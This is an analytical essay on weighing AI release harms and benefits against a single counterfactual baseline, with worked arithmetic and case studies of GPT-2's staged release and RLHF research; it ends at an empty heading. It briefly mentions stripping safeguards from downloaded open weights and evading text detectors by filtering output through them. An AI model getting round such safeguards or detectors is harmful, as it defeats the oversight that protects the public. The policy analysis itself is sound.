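# Counting AI harms and AI benefits against the same baseline

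## What "available elsewhere" means for harms and for benefits

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model, or to let someone else release one, has to weigh the harm it could do against the good. Both depend on what people can already do without it. Much of a new model's usefulness, and some of its danger, is already present in search engines, textbooks, older models and rival companies' models. Arguments about releases therefore often depend on the claim that a capability is "available elsewhere". The claim is as relevant to benefits as to harms, but people often apply it to only one of them.

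In a hypothetical case, a company has built a model that finds security flaws in software, and two reviewers advise it on release. The first recommends release because criminals can already get a similar tool from three other developers, so the model would hardly help them, while hospitals and small firms would use it to find and fix thousands of flaws. The second recommends holding the model back because hospitals and small firms can already get a similar tool from the same three developers, so they would gain little, while criminals would use the model to break into hospitals. The reviewers agree on every fact, but each discounts only one side for what is available elsewhere, the harms in the first case and the benefits in the second, and counts the other side in full.

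### Baselines, marginal risk and marginal benefit

Governments that appraise policies have a standard way to guard against this mistake, which is to measure all of a policy's effects against a single picture of the world without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) defines this baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed regulation. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, calls the outcome expected if the proposal does not go ahead "business as usual" and uses it as the benchmark for the costs and benefits of every other option.

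The baseline for an AI release is the state of the world without the decision being judged. A matched baseline is the same for harms and benefits. It has to be a forecast, because rivals will keep developing their models while a company holds its own back. The Mercatus Center, a US policy research centre, quotes a warning from Circular A-4, a White House guide to regulatory analysis, that an analyst who assumes technology would stay unchanged without a rule, when change is likely, will overstate both the rule's benefits and its costs.

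Marginal risk is the harm a decision adds beyond what would happen under the baseline, and marginal benefit is the good it adds. The term "marginal risk" entered the AI debate mainly through arguments over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted this comparison and applied it to both the additional risks and the additional benefits of open weights, relative to closed models and other technologies.

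Other sources compare harms and benefits less evenly. In a public comment that NTIA quotes, the data company Databricks held that the "benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks". This weighs all of the benefits against only the added risks, though it may just be loose phrasing. A subtler version of this mismatch appears in a careful document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai. They reason that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But their long list of benefits, from independent auditing to work in neglected languages, mostly contrasts open models with closed ones. It leaves out the open models that people can already download, which supply many of the same benefits. Later they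 do tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, which is the right comparison.

The choice of baseline matters even when harms and benefits are measured against the same one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already released. It reviews company safety policies, finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warns that post-AI baselines can let many small increases in risk accumulate. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, uses a pre-AI baseline for one kind of harm. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).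 Information available in a textbook is therefore excluded, but information available only from a competitor's chatbot is not.

It is easy to mix these two baselines without noticing. A developer may compare its model's dangers with those of the worst rival on the market, then compare its benefits with a world where nobody has an AI assistant. Each comparison is reasonable by itself, but subtracting the harms from the benefits gives a meaningless result because the two are measured against different baselines.

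### The arithmetic of a mismatch

Counterfactual availability is the extent to which people could get the same capability without the release. What matters for the verdict is how much of the harm or benefit would in fact have come about through other models or tools, and that fraction is the substitution share. The two can differ, because people do not always pick up what they could get (the question of counterfactual possession). Write H for the gross harm that people would do with the model and B for the gross benefit, in the same units, and s_H and s_B for the two substitution shares. Then

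net effect = (1 − s_B)B − (1 − s_H)H.

If the same share s of the harms and of the benefits is available elsewhere, the formula reduces to (1 − s)(B − H). Since 1 − s is never negative, substitutes can shrink the net effect but cannot reverse its sign. A release that would do net harm without substitutes still does net harm with them, though less, unless s = 1, when the decision to release makes no difference.

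Suppose that H = 100 and B = 60.

| Treatment of substitutes | s_H | s_B | Added harm | Added benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Discount both sides | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Discount harm alone | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Discount benefit alone | 0 | 0.8 | 100 | 12 | −88 |
| Shares that really differ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 24 | +14 |

The two reviewers in the invented case agree about the facts, but their answers, shown in the third and fourth rows, differ by 128 points. The matched answer is a net harm of 8. A harm that small may not justify a restriction with large drawbacks of its own, such as the cost of enforcement, but it gives no positive reason to release.

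If substitutes really would replace 90% of the harm but only 60% of the benefit, as in the last row, the release does good on balance, and insisting on equal shares would give the wrong answer. The shares therefore don't have to be equal, but a claim that they differ is empirical and needs evidence.

The closer the substitutes, the more precise the evidence must be to determine the sign of the net effect. With these values of H and B, the sign flips once (1 − s_H) falls below 0.6 × (1 − s_B). At s_B = 0.8, that happens when s_H passes 0.88, a gap of eight percentage points. At s_B = 0.95, it happens when s_H passes 0.97, a gap of two. Nobody can estimate substitution to within two points, so when close substitutes exist, the sign is often impossible to determine, though the stakes of the single decision are correspondingly small.

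Each share is also an average over many uses. A harm share of 0.8 could mean that substitutes replace four-fifths of every kind of misuse. It could also mean that they replace all of the ordinary fraud, which accounts for 80 points of harm, and none of some new attack that accounts for 20. The model adds 20 points of harm either way, but in the second case all of it comes from the new attack, so a developer might be able to remove it and still release the model.

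### Attack and defence

Harms and benefits are hardest to separate in security, because the same skill can produce both. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second International AI Safety Report that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities let defenders patch early and may also help attackers find a way in.

Uplift is how much better someone does a task with a model than without it. Defensive uplift is uplift to people who prevent, detect or repair harm. Net marginal risk is the added uplift to attackers minus the added uplift to defenders, both measured from the same baseline. Suppose a model's gross uplift to attackers is worth 100 points of extra damage, its gross uplift to defenders averts 70 points, and 80% of each is available elsewhere (a substitution share of 0.8). The release then adds 20 points of damage and averts 14, so net marginal risk is 6. An assessor who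 discounts only the attackers' uplift gets 20 − 70 = −50 and wrongly concludes that the release greatly reduces risk.

Most of those 70 points would have existed anyway, and the subtraction includes only gains that are missing from the baseline. A hospital that would have bought a rival's scanner next month gets one a month sooner because of the release, or perhaps only gets a lower price. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software and could never have paid for the rival's scanner may gain the full benefit.

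*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, sets out six steps that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose for assessing the risk of open models: specify the threat, analyse the existing risk without open models, analyse the existing defences without open models, give evidence of the marginal risk, analyse how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. This order is useful here because it accounts for existing attacks and defences before estimating what the release adds. The steps concern risk, but anyone who also wants to credit the release with helping defenders has to measure that help against the same baseline.

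An assessor who has already subtracted defensive uplift to get net marginal risk cannot count it again as a benefit. Suppose the release in the example also adds 4 points of unrelated good. The total is 4 − 6 = −2, where the 6 already reflects the 14 points of defence. If those 14 points are also added to the benefits, the total becomes 18 − 6 = +12. Tse and colleagues list defensive capabilities among the benefits of open weights, and they also count the help that open weights give to defenders as "societal resilience", which raises the level of risk that a society can absorb. They do not propose adding the two together, but a developer who applied their framework literally could count the same defensive benefit twice.

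A large defensive uplift does not by itself determine the effect on net risk. According to Tse and colleagues, that effect depends on whether defences adapt faster and more widely than open models' capabilities grow and attackers gain access to them. This varies by field. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

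### When the substitute arrives later

Often no substitute exists on the day of release, but everyone expects one. The release then gives its users a head start, the time they have a capability before others get an equivalent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains that head starts end because chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, which lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, so they stay ahead even as each capability spreads. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

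If a full substitute arrives after T months, harms and benefits both count for T months. From then on both would have happened without the release. With benefits of b a month and harms of h a month,

net effect = T(b − h) + L_B − L_H,

where L_B and L_H stand for the benefits and harms that last beyond the window because of what people did inside it. A patch stays applied and stolen data stays stolen.

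Suppose b = 10, h = 15 and T = 6. Leaving lasting effects aside, the release does 60 points of good and 90 of harm, a net of −30. Someone who stops counting harms after six months, because attackers will have a substitute by then, but counts benefits for two years gets 240 − 90 = +150. This is another form of the mismatch in the previous section. Over 24 months, a perfect substitute that arrives at month six gives a substitution share of 0.75 for both harms and benefits.

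The lasting terms can change the verdict, so they need the same care. Suppose defenders with the new model patch a flaw in the second month. Without the release, they would have had the substitute in month six and patched the flaw in month eight. The benefit of the earlier patch is therefore only the break-ins it stops before month eight. Some of those would have come in months six and seven, when attackers would also have had the substitute and the flaw would still have been open. This part of the benefit falls after the window and belongs in L_B. The same comparison applies to stolen records. If the thieves would have taken them in month six anyway, the release brought the theft forward by a few months, but if defenders would have closed the hole first, the release caused the whole loss.

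It therefore matters a great deal who holds the capability during those T months. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the interval to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. But they add that some domains, such as biotechnology, may favour offence so heavily that even a better model does not protect anyone.

### What can make the shares differ

One possible reason is access. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company cannot replace a model on its own machines with a closed model hosted elsewhere, however capable that model is. For this hospital, s_B is near zero even if closed models are widely available. NTIA notes that open weights let users keep their data to themselves, which matters in healthcare and finance. But running a model privately also frees a criminal from the developer's monitoring, and removing the safeguards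 from downloaded weights is easier than getting round those of a closed service. A closed model is therefore a poor substitute for both the hospital and the criminal, while an older open-weight model of similar ability would be a good one. Differences in access produce unequal shares only where something blocks one group and not the other, such as a law that only honest users obey, a price that only organised criminals can pay, or a vetting scheme that admits hospitals and excludes strangers.

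People also differ in their ability to switch. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for one dangerous model to fully replace another for misuse. Bad actors must know about the other model, be able to move to it with little friction, and gain nothing extra from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. When two models with different strengths do more together than either does alone, the second can add more harm than it would do by itself, which makes s_H negative.

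All three conditions also apply to honest users, who may not know the alternatives, may have built their software around one model, and may get more from two models than from one. Which group switches more easily depends on who is in it. A professional criminal can probably change tools in an afternoon, while a hospital's purchasing department takes a year. That makes s_H higher than s_B and favours release. An impulsive amateur who has heard of only one famous chatbot will not go looking for an obscure one, which makes s_H lower. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Those actors are also the most likely to know every alternative. But Tse and colleagues also point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users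 to run, so amateurs could misuse these models too.

The remaining reason is that some harms saturate once the capability is available. If dangerous information is already public, a second source adds little, while a tutoring model does more good with every student who uses it. Here s_H really is high and s_B is low. But many cases go the other way. Williams and colleagues observe that accidents, such as bad medical advice or help with a suicide attempt, increase with the number of people exposed, whatever rival models are doing. Some benefits also saturate. Once one team has found and fixed a flaw in shared software, finding it again adds no benefit.

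Independent accidents hardly substitute for one another. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, compares an AI developer to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, one such laboratory carries a risk of about 11%, and two carry about 21%, so the first laboratory's existence does not excuse the risk added by the second. The example fails as an objection to marginal risk itself, because a correct calculation would show that the second laboratory's marginal risk is large. But it is a valid objection to applying a discount that suits misuse to accidents.

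### Moral weight belongs in the weights

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good, or that a small chance of mass death should count for more than its expected value. They may be right, and if so, the harm term should have an explicit multiplier that others can see and dispute. With shares of 0.8 on both sides and a weight of 3 on harm, the example comes to 12 − 3 × 20 = −48.

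Refusing to discount harm has the same effect, but through a hidden weight. Counting all 100 points when the release adds only 20 multiplies harm by five, which gives the −88 in the table (12 − 5 × 20). Discounting only harm likewise puts a hidden weight of five on benefits. The hidden weight is 1/(1 − s), so it grows as substitutes get better, reaching 20 when s is 0.95. No moral theory recommends caring more about a harm because people could more easily have done it by other means. The UK government's *Green Book* also keeps such judgements out of the baseline. Its appraisers separately analyse how effects fall on different social groups, and do not adjust business as usual to favour one of them.

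A developer may refuse to take part in something harmful even if others will do it regardless. This view about responsibility may be a good reason not to release a model, but it isn't evidence of what the release would change.

### One release, one company's policy, or a rule for all

A baseline is the world without the decision, so it depends on which decision is being judged. When a company judges one release, its rivals' models belong in the baseline. When it judges a policy that will govern all its releases for years, the baseline is the world in which it follows some other policy, and the comparison includes how rivals would respond to each policy. When a legislature considers a rule for every developer, the models that the rule would stop no longer count as substitutes. In the running example, both shares might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 because only older tools would remain, and allowing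 the releases would then cause a net harm of 32 instead of 8. The rule would be worth having even if each company's own release made little difference.

Williams and colleagues give a legal analogy in which a miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved him by protecting its workers, so the marginal harm of each is zero, even though together they killed him. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five mines liable.

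In the discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS*, one argument was that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply used invented numbers to show that the gap could be much larger. In its example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe enough, and the first to build it decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is then about 89%. If one developer drops out, it is still about 86%, so the withdrawal removes roughly a thirtieth of the danger. A rule that stopped all three would remove all of it.

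Even a legislature cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so those models stay in the baseline. NTIA therefore counts only the risks and benefits that future open models would add. It also says that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

Rules can also make the shares differ. Suppose a ban on some kind of model binds hospitals, which obey it, but not criminals, who use stolen or foreign copies. Then s_H stays at 0.8 while s_B drops to 0.2. Allowing the releases would add 48 points of benefit and 20 of harm, so the ban would be a net loss. If the ban did reach most criminals, s_H would fall too, and allowing the releases would again add more harm than benefit. The case for or against the ban therefore depends on how many criminals would get the model anyway.

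## The staged release of GPT-2 and the test that followed it

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had to guess how many people would get such a model even if it withheld its own. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, it continued a passage reasonably about half the time. With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

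OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It hoped only that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. The value of the delay depended on how people used it.

### Nine months of staged release

In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. One of its reasons was that many others could already train a model of that quality. It also considered how much people wanted the models for beneficial purposes, but did not say how much of that demand other people's models would meet.

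OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Spammers and outside researchers who want to build detectors can't use a copy kept inside a company's laboratory, so these replications made the capability much less available than their number suggests.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one. OpenAI treated the small increase of 0.19 over the August version as a reason to release the full model. But the baseline for that increase was OpenAI's own model from three months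 earlier. The increase over the May version was 0.84, more than four times as large. Small increases can accumulate in this way under a post-AI baseline.

OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and noted that motivated actors could replicate language models without its help. It said it was releasing the weights to help people detect GPT-2's output. That benefit should be measured against what was possible without the release too. Since May, researchers had been able to download roughly 250,000 samples of text from each size of GPT-2, including the largest, and could train detectors on them. With the weights, they could also test detectors against fine-tuned versions (versions that someone has trained further for a particular purpose) and against other ways of generating text. This was useful because fine-tuning makes detection harder, but it is only part of the value of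 detection research.

### What critics expected others to supply

Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai made the most careful early case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that renting 80 processors for a month would reproduce the model for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He expected the worst misuse to come from a foreign power trying to swing an election, and he thought the best defence was to put the same tools in the hands of many ordinary people and small organisations. If he was right, more of the harm than of the benefit would occur even without release, because a foreign power could easily afford to reproduce the model and these defenders could not. Howard still did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, because withholding it would give everyone at least a couple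 of months to prepare.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that text generators deceive people rather than physically destroy things, so public awareness is the best protection, as it had been with Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, argued against release because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

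Zhang's article also contains two mismatches. He doubted that GPT-2 was better than language models already available to everyone. If he was right, its misuse was less worrying, but researchers lost little by going without it. And he counted the harm of one model while crediting its release with preserving the whole field's culture of openness. To match that benefit, he should have counted the harm from every model released under the same norm of openness.

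Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington had led work on Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he argued that defenders needed Grover's weights but a serious adversary would not bother with them, because training the largest version cost only $35,000 and such an adversary could afford a bigger model. But a social media company can afford $35,000 as easily as a hostile government can. The argument works only for defenders who are poorer than the attackers, such as university groups, and Zellers's team did give the largest model to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

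Students then tested how hard replication was. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, by Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, described training a full-size model with about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of his own money and free computing from Google. He planned to release it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. His *Addendum* reported that the model was far worse than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109. He had matched OpenAI's hardware and the published design, but small differences in training had made his model worse. He decided not to release it. Claims that others have "replicated" a model therefore need to be checked by testing the copy.

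Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 soon after the August release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, adapted Grover's code, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google, and got results similar to OpenAI's on most of their tests. They published the weights, arguing that withholding them was futile because many others could replicate the model, and that such models were the best available means of countering machine-written text. This argument discounts the harm of release because others could build the model anyway, but it doesn't discount the defensive benefit, even though anyone able to build a copy for misuse could also build one for detection.

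### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned the dispute into a general test of whether publishing a piece of research would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help those trying to stop them. Seger and colleagues later applied the test to open-weight models. It covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not economic or scientific benefits, so a bad result is not by itself a reason to withhold the research.

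How much publication helps attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. It also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which includes whether they would read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge to attack. Publication therefore most helps people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps the less expert, and trained weights help people who cannot pay for training.

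The same two factors apply to defenders, but knowledge alone does not protect anyone, so three more follow:

- **Resources for finding solutions.** How many more people or organisations will work on a defence once they know of the problem?
- **Availability of effective solutions.** Can a modest change remove the weakness, or is it built into the system? Can defenders detect an attack, and does detecting it stop it?
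- **Cost of spreading the solution.** Can one organisation fix the problem for everyone, or must millions of people each change something?

Shevlane and Dafoe ask separately whether attackers and defenders would have the knowledge without publication, because the two groups contain different people. A government running a disinformation campaign may well employ researchers who could build a text generator unaided, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all wrongdoers by the most capable ones. Many others have less talent and computing power. The defenders may be companies like Facebook, which have large research staffs and would be the most likely to make the discovery independently. In that case, publication would give many attackers new knowledge but add very little to what the main defenders know.

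Howard had assumed rich attackers and poor defenders, and so reached nearly the opposite view from Shevlane and Dafoe. Both assumptions are plausible, and the disagreement is about who would do most of the harm and who would do most to prevent it. Howard's assumption seems closer to the truth for election interference by a state, while Shevlane and Dafoe's seems closer for spam and fake reviews on a large platform.

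Shevlane and Dafoe make one exception to counterfactual possession that affects the baseline. They would exclude from the decision researchers' common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and have researchers ask instead what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could cite the others as its excuse. Willison (2026) quotes an email from court evidence in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this kind of reasoning. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, before a rival did, partly because this would discourage others from releasing similar ones.

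The framework lists the exception under attackers, but an assessor has to apply it to defenders as well to keep the baseline the same for both.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had at first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued, citing security research, that the danger was a reason for openness.

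Publishing a software flaw tends to favour defence. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users easily. Publication favours defence less when a fix is harder to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand all over the world.

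Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are even harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch or would want to. Warning the public about fake text may lead readers to distrust true text as well.

Detection was the closest equivalent to a software patch for GPT-2, but it was weak. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. Suppose a detector errs 5% of the time in both directions, and 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written. It flags 9,500 of those and 49,500 posts by people, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human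 ones. Attackers can also run their text through a public detector and post only what passes. Grover's developers found that text filtered this way was harder to catch unless they retrained the detector on it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary, expect the balance to vary within AI, and accept that many misuses will have some workable defence.

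### The same replication on both sides

For GPT-2, the access that each group had without a full release by OpenAI changed during 2019.

| Period | People who might misuse GPT-2 | Researchers building detectors |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Had to train their own copy | Had to train their own copy |
| May to August | Still had to train their own | Had samples of the full model's text; some had GPT-2 or Grover itself |
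| After the Brown release | Could download OpenGPT-2 | Could download OpenGPT-2 |

In the middle period, many defenders had a partial substitute through vetting that attackers lacked. The substitution share was therefore probably higher for defensive benefits than for harms, which favoured continued withholding. The share was lower for other benefits than for defensive ones, because a small company that wanted to build a writing assistant lacked that substitute, just as a spammer did.

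Once the Brown students had published their weights, critics could fairly say that withholding the original GPT-2 no longer prevented much harm. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's release in November brought little benefit to detector builders or anyone else who could use the copy. The students' own decision to publish changed the most, because it gave both attackers and defenders a model that neither could previously download. The students had justified publishing by saying that their replication was not unique, but the earlier replicators had kept their models private.

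To train their copy of GPT-2, the Brown graduate students built OpenWebText, a public substitute for OpenAI's unpublished dataset. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month four years later. This benefit belongs in the baseline for judging the November release and should not be credited to the release itself, because the students built the dataset while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2.

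### Text generators since GPT-2

By 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, as Willison reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). That year Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark thought that well-founded forecasts of AI harms do come true eventually, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting when the harms would arrive, how large they would be and how severe. All three affect how useful a head start is. Nine months of preparation helps little if the serious misuse begins years later with a different model.

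Later models are persuasive enough to misuse. In *Import AI 414*, Clark described a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. The experiment measured this ability, not how often people misuse it, and the ability is as useful to a teacher as to a propagandist. The result is also little evidence for or against releasing GPT-2's weights, since withholding them would not have stopped anyone from training a stronger model in 2025. It is more relevant to publishing the method, because Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging research by all the models developed from it. On that view, an assessment of OpenAI's February 2019 paper should include some of the harm from later deception and some of the benefit from later teaching.

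## Alignment research that would have been done anyway: the case of RLHF

Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second would rate highly. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, developed RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose success in the winter of 2022–23 drew a lot of investment into AI.

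The researchers can answer that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF, but then its safety benefits would also have come without them.

### Christiano's two baselines

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

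He gave several reasons for such a low figure. RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more important, it was also more certain that others would do it. Avoiding it would also have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. The baseline here is a world in which companies first use other methods and then adopt RLHF a little later.

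Christiano used a different baseline for the benefits. He argued that researchers can hardly work on the harder alignment problems, or test their ideas about what will go wrong, until someone has built the basic solution. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same machinery. Building RLHF also gave researchers practical experience. He contrasted all this with an alignment community that deliberately avoids any problem whose solution would make AI useful. That is a world without practical alignment work, whereas his baseline for harms is a world in which RLHF arrives late. If a product team had introduced RLHF a year later, safety researchers could have studied it and built on it from then on. Christiano put no number on the benefits, so the mismatch does not make a calculation wrong, but his post discounts the harms for what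 others would have done without doing the same for the benefits.

One of his premises also implies that the benefits were smaller than he allows. He expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, which is partly why he thinks slowing AI earlier would have gained little. If he is right about when that work happens, a head start for safety researchers working with much weaker models was worth little too.

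### The argument in the comments

One commenter estimated that ChatGPT's effect was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of it to RLHF. The commenter doubted that others would have done the RLHF work soon, since the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The commenter also recalled that people working on RLHF had defended its value by saying it would probably not happen without them. They could not consistently say this about the benefits and then call the harms inevitable.

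Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen. He said it would have come later, when it mattered commercially, and that doing it early was valuable because people could start sooner on the next problem. In this reply, the harm and the benefit are measured against the same baseline, since both come from RLHF arriving early.

Christiano also wanted to measure the harm by how much investment was moved forward in time, and by how long. When the commenter explained that the $10 billion was part of a $200–500 billion total, Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5% and guessed that it might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at all as one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen. These figures are guesses about a product, and RLHF was one part of that product.

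Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing inevitable work sooner still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right on both points, but if the work was inevitable, both its harms and its benefits were smaller, so inevitability cannot show that it did more good than harm.

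Christiano supplied the best evidence that the early start had limited benefits. He said the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only later. Researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile studied methods suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

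Christiano's claim that imitation could make a chatbot nearly as good provides a better case for unequal discounts. If he was right, imitation was a close substitute for RLHF in products. It was a poor substitute for researchers studying what happens when a model learns to satisfy an imperfect judge, so the substitution share would be higher for the harm than for the benefit. The evidence for his claim was limited. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically that the first commenter called it economically unviable. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the commenter concluded that the substitutes were inadequate. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since older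 models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the claim that RLHF was inevitable. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could have gone unused for some time. The longer RLHF would otherwise have been delayed, the greater both the harm and the benefit of having developed it early.

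### Whether it matters who goes first

Christiano also said that doing things "in a different way" matters. He thought early work on RLHF pushed people towards a cleaner and more flexible method, when they might otherwise have settled for improvised fixes that gave developers no way to adjust what a model was rewarded for. If the first version of a technique shapes what people later build on it, the benefit of a good first version can last long after others would have produced a worse one.

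This is the best defence of discounting the harms more than the benefits, but it conflicts with another of Christiano's arguments. To show that RLHF was inevitable, he argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done the same thing or "something else equally good". If the alternative was equally good, the early work did little to change what people built. If it was worse, the early work made ChatGPT a better product and caused more acceleration than Christiano estimated, because a cleaner and more flexible method is also easier to sell.

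The defence could still succeed if safety researchers left behind something that product teams would not have developed, such as a habit of testing for deception. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* makes this kind of argument about whole companies. It imagines a history in which the early labs weren't concerned with safety, and argues that people who blame the safety movement for speeding up AI overlook the other effects of that concern. An imagined history can show what to look for, but it can't establish that the other path would have been worse. Anyone who credits the pioneers with a lasting change in the field's direction must also count any lasting increase in its speed against them.

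### A technique that arrives six months early

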